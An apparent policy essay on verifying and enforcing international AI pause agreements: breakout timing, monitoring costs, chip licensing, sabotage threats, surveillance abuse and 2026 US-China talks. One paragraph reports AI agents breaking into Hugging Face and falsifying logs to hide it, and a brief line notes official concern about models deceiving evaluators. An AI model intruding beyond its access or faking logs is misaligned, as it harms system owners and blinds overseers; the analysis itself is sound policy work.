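Suppose both countries agree to pause, and the follower secretly carries on. The response window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme. Both countries' stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, with compute doubling every six months. If the follower complies for a year before cheating, it therefore needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and if it complies for two years, it needs 5.7, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed. A verifier that needs ten months to detect a secret advance would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

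Gan then asks when both governments would prefer to comply. Each government's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one breaks out and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the leader detects the breakout in time, it restarts, and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as when both pause.

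As the window shrinks, the countries have to pay for more monitoring to keep that chance at 32%. But neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. In the example, monitoring costs more than that once the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

That date depends heavily on the inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
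| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and doesn't rely on diffusion | Never holds |

Gan describes all the payoffs as illustrative and says that no evidence guides some of them. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If that is right, the window in Gan's example would be too short from the start.

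The model also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat. Yet in Gan's own simulation, a follower that overtakes a paused leader still loses the race, because the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the most advanced level first. The 18.9-month figure therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack.

A 32% chance of detection may deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but it would do little to reassure the other side, since a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. Even if the two countries spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring, the chance of timely detection at the start would be only about 49%. A 90% chance would require about three and a half times as much monitoring as that gain could pay for. The example supports the claim that the time to respond shrinks as chips accumulate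 better than it supports the claim that a pause could last a year and a half.

### What would lengthen the window?

The verifier could gain time by watching for the construction of data centres. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, while the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one would take 12. If a government had to build a site for 100,000 chips before using it for 29 days, a verifier that noticed the construction could have about five months to respond instead of one. Watching for construction doesn't help with sites the government built before the agreement, or with an open breakout that uses declared data centres.

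Inspectors working inside laboratories could also detect violations sooner. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that they question employees and inspect equipment by hand. Inspectors might then hear about preparations for a run before it began.

Reducing the number of chips lengthens the breakout. Halving a stock of 100,000 chips doubles the training time from 29 days to 58. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed much more easily than they can check what a working chip is doing, but a destroyed chip can't do useful work, including safety research. Sealed storage would be less wasteful. A government that broke the seals would alert the other side at once, and would then have to reinstall the chips before it could use them.

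Chips could also be designed to stop working unless someone regularly renewed their permission to run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting many security circuits on each chip. Each circuit generates a random number, and an outside authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The circuit checks the signature and then adds to the amount the chip is allowed to run. A shielded chip in an unknown place would still stop when its allowance ran out, even though it couldn't receive an "off" signal.

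The size of the allowance then limits how much computation a government could do after breaking the agreement. If 100,000 chips each had a week's allowance left at that point, they could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well below 10^26, but if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after two years it would be enough to reach the capability that had required 10^26. The authoriser would therefore have to issue shorter allowances as algorithms improved. Chips made without the circuits would not be limited in this way.

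A treaty could also lower its FLOP limit over time, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that it would have to. They add that any given limit will become harder to enforce as better chips let the necessary hardware fit into smaller sites and methods of training over slow connections let it be spread among many.

Lowering the limit keeps the same capability forbidden, but it doesn't restore the lost time. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then after one year a government with 10,000 hidden chips could reach that capability in 96 days instead of 289, whatever limit the treaty sets. To keep the time at 289 days, the verifier would have to get much better at finding chips, so that the hidden stock shrank to about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two.

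An expiry date could help if it made the parties resume AI development before a secret project could catch up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a fixed time limit, followed by a vote on renewal, as easy to verify. But developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing for a race. The paper suggests that if a country withdraws early, the remaining members should at least have enough time to stay ahead of it. A notice period would give them that time only if the withdrawing country kept its chips under inspection until the period ended.

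In Gan's model, both countries can gain time by also committing to the same safety research and verifying it, which makes a pause more valuable and cheating less tempting. In the example, cooperation then holds until month 25.5 instead of 18.9, even though the follower could catch up just as quickly.

### What would the response be?

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals doesn't cover what should trigger a response to a violation or how governments should settle disputes about one. These questions affect the timing as much as the sensors do. If two governments start discussing their options only after an alarm, they could easily use up a 30-day window. An agreement could set the steps and deadlines in advance, for example an explanation within two days, an inspection within a week, and suspension of all large training runs if the accused government refuses. Short deadlines leave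 less time to find out whether a faulty chip caused the alarm, so the early steps would have to be easy to reverse.

In Gan's game, a government responds to a violation by restarting development. That threat works only if the government would rather race than wait. Gan also runs the game with a much higher risk, an 80% chance that a race ends in catastrophe. In that version, the leader would at first rather keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, so no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and cooperation then holds only until month 10.4. A government that believes a race would be disastrous therefore needs some other response.

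Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a breakdown of the deal would lead to the destruction of computing power built since the deal began, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each country might control switches that disable its rival's new chips. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that an attack on them would be less likely to start a world war. Destroying the new computing power would remove much of what a government could gain by openly leaving the deal, but it wouldn't affect hidden chips or chips from before the deal.

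The plan's supporters answer that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes its estimate that such a project would have less than a 10% chance of winning, but disputes the conclusion that cheating wouldn't be worth it. The reader argues that China might gain simply because the agreement had slowed the United States down. This is a fair objection to any calculation that treats winning as the only benefit of cheating.

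Other strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage. They argue that a state that saw a rival close to dominance in AI could covertly disrupt the rival's training runs or, if necessary, physically damage its data centres. Because each side could do this to the other, they expect that neither would try for dominance. The proposal is called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Its supporters, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities.

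The main attraction of sabotage is speed, because if prepared in advance it might take days, while sanctions take years. It also doesn't require the violator's consent. But Lawfare calls the claim that a country could disable a rival's AI without starting a full-scale war "hotly contested", and notes that a country losing a race for decisive military technology has a strong incentive to attack before it is too late. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* calls the resulting balance profoundly uneasy and prefers a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* takes sabotage seriously enough to ask how countries could prepare for it together, but lists de-escalation and emergency communication among the unsolved problems.

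Sabotage also requires knowing which data centre to target, and a secret breakout would use a hidden one. If the violator finishes training before the sabotage happens, it can copy the weights to other sites, and damaging the original data centre will no longer remove the capability. The threat is therefore most credible against large, visible projects, where other responses are also most likely to arrive in time.

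## How could the monitoring itself be abused?

A verifier that sees more usually gets earlier warning, so a government that fears a breakout has a reason to keep adding monitoring. Each addition also gives power to whoever runs the monitoring. In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler rejects the common view that people must either accept invasive surveillance or remain vulnerable, which he thinks rests on unstated assumptions about how monitoring systems collect, filter and share information. His main example is a domestic system that looks for planned hijackings, bombings or bioterrorism while "reliably precluding mass surveillance".

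### Two ways to watch a population

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what a state would have to do if almost anyone could make a weapon that destroys a city. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the penalty, so the state would have to stop each attack in advance.

Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI software interprets the recordings in real time. If something looks suspicious, an officer sees the live feed and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that if the tags cost $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world output. He deliberately gave the device an Orwellian name, the "freedom tag". He argues that dangerous inventions are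 one reason to strengthen monitoring, but he doesn't judge whether that reason outweighs the reasons against it.

Drexler's software would also read detailed data about a whole population, though he doesn't specify which data. It would run inside a sealed boundary and report only signs of a threat, which investigators could follow up with a limited number of queries.

The two systems have much in common. Bostrom's could hide people's faces until an investigation needed them, and it would monitor its own officers for abuse. He also suggests "structured transparency" as a way to make such a system safer. The main difference is how much the people in charge can see. In Bostrom's Panopticon, officers can watch anyone the software flags as suspicious, with no limit on the number. Under Drexler's scheme, an agency limited to 1,000 questions a year can't follow 100 million people. This protects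 most people from being watched by other people, but both systems leave everyone exposed to monitoring by software.

### A hundred plotters among a hundred million

Suppose a country has 100 million people, and 100 of them are plotting an attack. A detector that finds 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of the people flagged is a plotter.

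Bostrom expects that after an attack had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This detector would flag about a thousand innocent people for every plotter. To lower that to a hundred, it would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.01% of innocent people.

Real detectors may do much worse. In December 2026, more than 600 scientists wrote to EU negotiators about software that searches private messages for child sexual abuse. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, they said nobody can currently build a reliable system with error rates below a few percent for detecting previously unknown images or grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. If a plot detector wrongly flagged 2% of 100 million people, it would flag two million innocent people, and about one flag in 20,000 would be right.

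A query budget limits the harm from false alarms, but it also limits how many plotters investigators find. If they can examine only 1,000 of the flagged people and choose them at random, they will investigate about 999 innocent people instead of 100,000, but they will find only about one plotter instead of 99. With 10,000 queries, they will find about ten plotters.

They could do better if the software checked its own flags before any person saw them. If a second check had the same error rates as the first but made its errors independently, it would leave 98 plotters and about 100 innocent people, few enough for a budget of 200 queries to cover. This is an advantage of letting software work inside the boundary. But both checks would read the same data, so they might make the same mistakes, such as flagging a novelist who is researching a bombing.

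Rationing is also poorly suited to the threat that worries Bostrom. If every plotter could destroy a city, missing even a few would be a disaster, so the government would face enormous pressure to raise the budget.

### Abuse by the people in charge

A budget of 1,000 queries is too small for watching a country but large enough for examining every leading opposition politician and many journalists. A government that wanted to do this could get around the protections in several ways:

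- It could widen the search terms, for example from planned bombings to "extremism", and then to organising protests.
- It could change the rules and raise the budget from 1,000 queries to 100,000.
- It could declare an emergency. Drexler's scheme deliberately gives investigators more access when there is substantial evidence of a serious threat, so whoever decides what counts as substantial controls that access.
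- It could give the keys to its own supporters.

Monitoring can be abused without breaking its encryption. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the authorities activated only by warrant. Even if they respected the law for many years, the system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if the wrong people took over. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism".

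Bostrom's partial answer is that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one built in a panic. That would help only if the careful system's rules survived the panic. He also concedes that a system that works as intended might inspire imitations without the same democratic safeguards.

### Apple's photo scanner

In August 2021, Apple announced a system that resembled Drexler's scheme in some ways. Software called NeuralHash would have checked photos on iPhones for known images of child sexual abuse before they were uploaded to iCloud, Apple's storage service. It would have read many private photos to look for one narrow kind of match. Lawfare noted that the program would not have been optional.

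Apple postponed the plan within a month, after an outcry over possible misuse for surveillance, as DW's *US: Apple delays rollout of iPhone child abuse scanning tool* (2021) reported. It dropped the plan in December 2022, according to MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022). Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, gave a fuller explanation in an August 2023 letter. Pitz's *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan* reproduces the whole letter.

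Neuenschwander argued that scanning for one kind of content could make people want to search for others, and asked how users could know that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity. If Apple built the system for one government, other countries might require the company to search for other kinds of data. Scanning would also give data thieves new ways to break in. Scanning on other platforms had already implicated innocent people who had shared ordinary pictures of their babies.

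Most of this was a forecast, since Apple never deployed the system. Apple also had a commercial reason to protect its reputation, because it had advertised with the slogan "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone." But the question about reconfiguration is hard to answer, because users can't lawfully inspect a database of abuse images. Even if Apple had published all its code, they couldn't have checked what their phones were searching for.

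### Europe's dispute over private messages

The European Union has been arguing about similar scanning for more than four years. Its privacy rules normally restrict scanning private messages, but a temporary exemption introduced in 2021 let companies search voluntarily for child sexual abuse. In 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order scanning too, even of encrypted messages. As safeguards, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, an independent judicial or administrative authority would have to issue each order, which could last up to 24 months for abuse images or 12 months for grooming.

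Parliament rejected scanning end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, and the member states eventually did too. The main dispute is now about voluntary scanning. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes the choice as between allowing services to scan all their users voluntarily and requiring them to scan those under suspicion.

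The temporary exemption expired on 3 April 2026, after Parliament refused by a single vote to extend it. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* reports that in July a majority of those voting wanted to reject the Council's plan to revive it, but they fell short of the 360 votes required. In a concession to Parliament, the revived exemption, which runs until April 2028, does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages or allow scanning them on the phone before encryption, according to Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*.

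On 1 December, a leaked document showed that Ireland, which held the Council's presidency, had proposed removing this explicit protection for encrypted messages from the permanent law. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, a netzpolitik.org report, quotes the German Bar Association's warning that this could allow scanning on phones. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the presidency had also considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of its political groups, though it denied having contacted them. The negotiators were due to finish on 8 December, but early that month it was far from certain that they would.

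The dispute shows how quickly governments can reopen a limit they have just accepted, though it has not shown that anyone used the scans against political opponents. Governments also have a serious reason to want scanning. Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child abuse images, told TechRadar that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the problem.

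Parliament's negotiators want each search limited to a particular suspect and known material, and approved by a judge. Drexler compares his scheme's extra access to a subpoena, but his software would have to read everyone's data before it could identify a suspect. That would break Parliament's proposed rule even if no person ever saw the data.

### Is it harmful if only a machine reads?

Some critics think collecting or reading private data is harmful in itself. The 600 scientists compared scanning messages before encryption to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes. EFF, an American digital-rights group, argues that companies can't scan people's devices this way and still keep their privacy promises.

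People behave differently if they think someone may be watching. Bostrom acknowledges that they might become "more guarded and blandly conventional". A query budget would do little about this, because ordinary people can't see whether an agency keeps to it. Stored data can also leak, or a later government can seize it, whatever rules applied when an agency collected it.

Apple seems to draw the line elsewhere. Its Communication Safety feature checks private pictures on children's devices for nudity, blurs any it finds and offers help. It doesn't send the pictures to Apple or report them to the company or the police. If the harm comes from reporting, Drexler's scheme is harder to defend than this feature, because the scheme's whole purpose is to report people to the authorities. Its defenders have to argue that the threat is serious enough to justify that.

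### Power over chips

AI verification is aimed at companies and governments, but it could also expose individuals, because a data centre's records include people's conversations with AI systems. In Cankaya's design, the prover stores copies of its network traffic so that the verifier can check samples later. A treaty could therefore give a government an archive of what its citizens had asked their chatbots. The better designs leave the data with the prover, so the rival government couldn't read the archive, but it also couldn't stop the government that held it from doing so.

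Baker and colleagues warn that verification could hinder innovation and "centralize information and power". They would limit it to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which would leave small users alone. That limit may not last, because as dangerous capabilities come to need less compute, a treaty has to cover smaller clusters to remain effective. One draft treaty would already monitor anything larger than 16 H100s. At that size, inspectors would be checking university departments and ordinary businesses, and the monitoring could spread this far without anyone acting in bad faith.

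Chips that need regular permission to run give more direct power to whoever grants it. If every chip needed a new licence each week, whoever signed the licences could shut down most of a country's AI within a week, perhaps over a trade dispute unrelated to the treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. If both the United States and China had to agree before a chip lost its licence, neither could act alone against the other, but they could still act together against India or Brazil. Giving more countries a veto would help, but it would slow the response to a real violation.

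Limits on training could also favour the companies that are already ahead. If a treaty banned new training runs above a certain size but let companies keep using existing models, the companies with the best models when it took effect would face less competition.

But verification could also spread access to AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, partly because it can't be sure how buyers will use them. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could verify how the chips are used, it could replace some blanket bans with narrower rules. Whether verification concentrates power therefore depends partly on the restrictions it replaces.

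Stronger control at home doesn't necessarily make other countries safer. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. He thinks better domestic surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but that it could just as plausibly worsen conflict between states.

### What each remedy assumes

The usual remedies for abuse all depend on institutions outside the monitoring system.

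| Remedy | What it is meant to prevent | What it assumes | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split keys | One office acting alone | Keyholders have different interests and can safely refuse | One leader appoints or threatens enough of them |
| Public code | Secret changes to the search | Outsiders are free to study the code, and can confirm that it is the code in use | The search terms stay secret |
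| Sunset clauses | Temporary powers becoming permanent | Legislators are willing to let a power end | They renew it, or revive it after it lapses |
| Courts | Searches without good reason | Judges are independent and have the evidence and time to decide | Nobody challenges a search they don't know about |

Suppose a search needs approval from three of five keyholders, and each has a 10% chance of giving in to an improper request. If they decide independently, the request succeeds less than 1% of the time. If all five follow the same party leader, that leader largely decides whether it succeeds.

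Sunset clauses had a mixed record in the European dispute. The scanning exemption lapsed in April, but the EU revived it less than four months later. However, the Council needed a new agreement to revive it, and Parliament used this to win protection for encrypted messages.

Court review works best with a small query budget. A panel of judges could study 1,000 requests a year with some care, but they would have to decide about 270 a day if investigators wanted to follow up all 100,000 flags.

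Making the monitoring code public conflicts with the need to keep some methods secret. Transpolitica's *Trustable monitoring*, which supports monitoring for weapons of mass destruction, accepts that would-be bombers will try to avoid detection, so the system will probably have to hide part of how it works. The paper proposes relying instead on "watchers of the watchers", who would themselves be checked by journalists, independent researchers and courts. It cites MI5, Britain's domestic security service, whose agents answer to internal supervisors, an independent commissioner and a committee of Parliament.

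Transpolitica also says that how far people can trust such monitoring depends on the overall quality of their political system. A government that controls the courts, the legislature and the press can defeat all of the remedies at once, so they can't be treated as independent layers of protection.

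## Would rival states accept the checks, and be safer for it?

Arms races are expensive for everyone in them, yet rivals seldom agree to stop. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a government won't limit its weapons unless it can see enough of its rival's to be sure that the rival is doing the same. But the monitoring that confirms compliance may also reveal where to strike. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, both go on arming, even if both would have preferred a deal.

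Iraq is one of their cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searching for banned weapons began investigating Saddam Hussein's security services, which were doing much of the hiding. American and British aircraft bombed some of those services in December 1998, and a few weeks later American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on them. Saddam therefore had a reason to obstruct the inspectors whether or not he had any banned weapons left.

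### Two thresholds

Suppose a government has 20 large AI data centres, and its rival won't feel assured until it has inspected 12 of them. But inspections reveal a centre's layout and security, and if the rival learned these for more than eight centres, it could cripple the whole programme by sabotage. No number of inspections would both reassure the rival and keep the programme safe.

Structured transparency can make a deal possible by reducing the number of inspections the rival needs or by raising the number the host can allow. Surprise checks on random samples might yield more evidence per visit, so that seven inspections would be enough. A sealed room that releases only a finding might reveal so little that the host could allow 15. But hiding information usually means the rival gets less evidence. If the rival trusted the sealed findings less and wanted 18 inspections, while the host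 could allow only 15, there would still be no deal, even though the host's secrets would be much safer than before. The tools help an agreement only if the rival ends up needing less disclosure than would endanger the host.

A mutual agreement has to pass this test for each side. A country with five large data centres might lose most of its computing power if a rival disabled three, so it could safely reveal far less than a country with 20. As breakout times shrink, each side also needs more evidence sooner, so a deal that was possible one year may be impossible the next.

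### When seeing more makes things worse

Inspectors need a list of chips and buildings to start work, and a saboteur needs the same list. Encryption can hide what a data centre computes, but not its address if inspectors have to visit. The Cold War superpowers could tell each other where their missile bases were partly because submarines at sea would have survived an attack on those bases. States have no equivalent backup for their data centres, except perhaps hidden ones, which verification is supposed to rule out.

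Verification can also show a government that it is ahead of its rival. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Washington had feared, and Roswell Gilpatric, a senior American official, announced the American advantage. Some historians think this helped push Nikita Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba the following year.

The same thing could happen in AI. Suppose two governments each value a pause at 60, winning an AI race at 100 and losing it at 0. If both think their chances are even, a race is worth 50 to each, so they pause. If they then exchange test results and learn that one of them has a 70% chance of winning, a race is worth 70 to that government, and it has a reason to end the pause. A check that reports only whether a model is under the agreed limit, and not how far under, avoids most of this problem.

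Proof of a violation can also pressure a government to respond. A leader who only suspects a small violation can raise it privately or overlook it to preserve the wider agreement, but once a formal finding shows that the rival ran 500 undeclared chips, the leader will have to explain at home why nobody has responded. The parties could share findings privately at first and give the accused government time to fix the problem, but there may not be enough time for that.

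Chinese officials have raised a different worry, that safety measures would encourage the United States to take more risks. Michèle Flournoy, who regularly met Chinese military officials for the Obama administration, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read* that they gave this as one reason for refusing to discuss a crisis hotline. They also wanted concessions in return, such as an end to American complaints about human rights.

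### The 2026 talks

Beijing has since accepted something like a hotline for AI. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. After Xi visited Washington in September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two sides would also set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The American announcement gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). During the visit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

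The channel is meant for a danger that already exists. In one incident described by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese hospital's computers in the same way, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack.

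A message saying "this was an accident" wouldn't settle whether the intrusion was deliberate, because an attacker would say the same. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that it was deliberate. If a guilty government would be just as likely as an innocent one to send the message, Beijing's estimate should stay at 30%. If the message came with records that a guilty government could convincingly fake only one time in ten, the estimate should fall to about 4%. Logs that the company had committed to before the incident might provide such evidence, but the two governments haven't said whether they will share any through the channel.

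Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes an American bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

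Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected an exchange of best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he instead announced that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

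VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement on human control of military AI. (SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.) Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's version and China's, in which Xi said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that it isn't clear whether a person would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole.

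The United States and China scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the September round.

Both governments could accept all this because it reveals almost nothing, which is also why it provides almost no assurance. It may still be a start, as the weak early nuclear agreements were. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

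Besides distrust, the checks face an institutional obstacle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither the American nor the Chinese government has an institution with both the expertise to test a leading model and the authority to act on the result. It attributes the collapse of an earlier AI dialogue to this gap. That dialogue began in Geneva in 2024 and did not continue under the next American president. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has only voluntary agreements with the leading American companies and no power to block a model's release. In April 2026, the White House forced out the center's new director after four days.

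### Who may look inside an AI company?

Governments and companies have accepted more scrutiny at home than the two powers have accepted from each other.

| Arrangement | What an outsider may see | Is anything checked? | Can the party refuse? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China incident channel and dialogue | Whatever the other government sends | No | Yes |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Nothing | No | Nobody has asked for access |
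| American executive order of June 2026 | A new model, for up to 30 days before release | Mainly its hacking abilities | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | A model during training, with an employee's access | Whether it has crossed agreed danger thresholds | Yes, the companies have only pledged it |
| White House accord | What a company shows its outside auditor | The company's internal controls | Yes |
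| EU AI Act | Documents, the model and, if necessary, source code | Compliance with the law, and serious risks | Only at the risk of a fine |
| Chinese rules on public AI services | Training data and algorithms, for regulators | Compliance with the law | No |

Embedded evaluators would see the most. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed them in September 2026. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the idea and that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Later that month, six technology companies signed the White House accord, which promises internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) fairly describes this as self-policing.

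Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. But they cover models on the European market and exclude purely military uses, so they wouldn't reach a secret government project.

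Chinese regulators can also inspect how a company trained the model behind a public service. Poe Zhao, who analyses Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that official Chinese guidance now lists risks such as models deceiving their evaluators. However, the rules don't give any independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model.

A rival state would get little from any of these arrangements. Beijing has no more reason to trust an evaluator chosen by Anthropic than Washington has to trust a Chinese regulator. The arrangements could still be useful preparation, because they would give evaluators experience and get laboratories used to keeping records for them.

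### Tools, a lead or shared terms

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI. The letter gave outsiders no new access to the companies. Fist and colleagues, who assessed the letter for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm. But they argue that governments couldn't pace AI in the way they would prefer without preparing now, and they recommend, among other things, speeding up work on verification so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements.

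In a paper that appeared on 24 November, Shih and colleagues also want research on verification that both the United States and China can trust. They argue that it could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. They describe three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Audits and interviews fit most naturally under the first, zero-knowledge proofs under the second, and network taps and chip features under the third. Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and need further testing, with public authorities and industry involved. For people who want the tools first, success would mean having a method ready before it was needed, after engineers from both countries had tried and failed to cheat it.

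Others would rather rely on staying ahead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This strategy requires keeping that lead, partly by restricting China's access to chips. A country two years ahead could survive being cheated for a while, so it would need less assurance that its rival was complying. It could also slow down for safety without being overtaken. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk at all.

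Beijing sees the same lead as the threat. Amodei's essay proposed pacing AI while blocking chip sales to China. When Reuters asked about it, China's foreign ministry replied that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Indian Express. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Chip restrictions may also make verification harder by giving China another reason to build its own chips, which American manufacturers can't count.

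Fist and colleagues want both the tools and a longer American lead over China, which they think would allow more time to manage the risks and strengthen America's negotiating position. That combination would work badly if Beijing came to see inspections as another way to keep China behind.

Chinese officials and state media tend to start with shared terms. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors on 13 November that the two countries should first define their common goals, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). He also objected to treating too many issues as matters of security. China Economic Net's commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) calls for the two countries to share experience and assess risks together so that they can agree on where AI may be used, how to keep it controllable, how to prevent misuse and how to handle emergencies. It criticises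 technology barriers and doesn't mention inspections. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes a narrower next topic, what developers must do before they release a system. On the official Chinese view, success would mean common rules, a more predictable relationship and fewer restrictions on technology.

This sequence makes technical sense, because inspectors can't check anything until the parties agree on what to check. But an American sceptic might suspect that it would let China make many promises without proving that it keeps them. The Shenzhen understanding supports both points. Nobody can check a promise about "major" military operations until the two governments decide which operations are major, and even then neither will have a way to find out whether the other is keeping its word.
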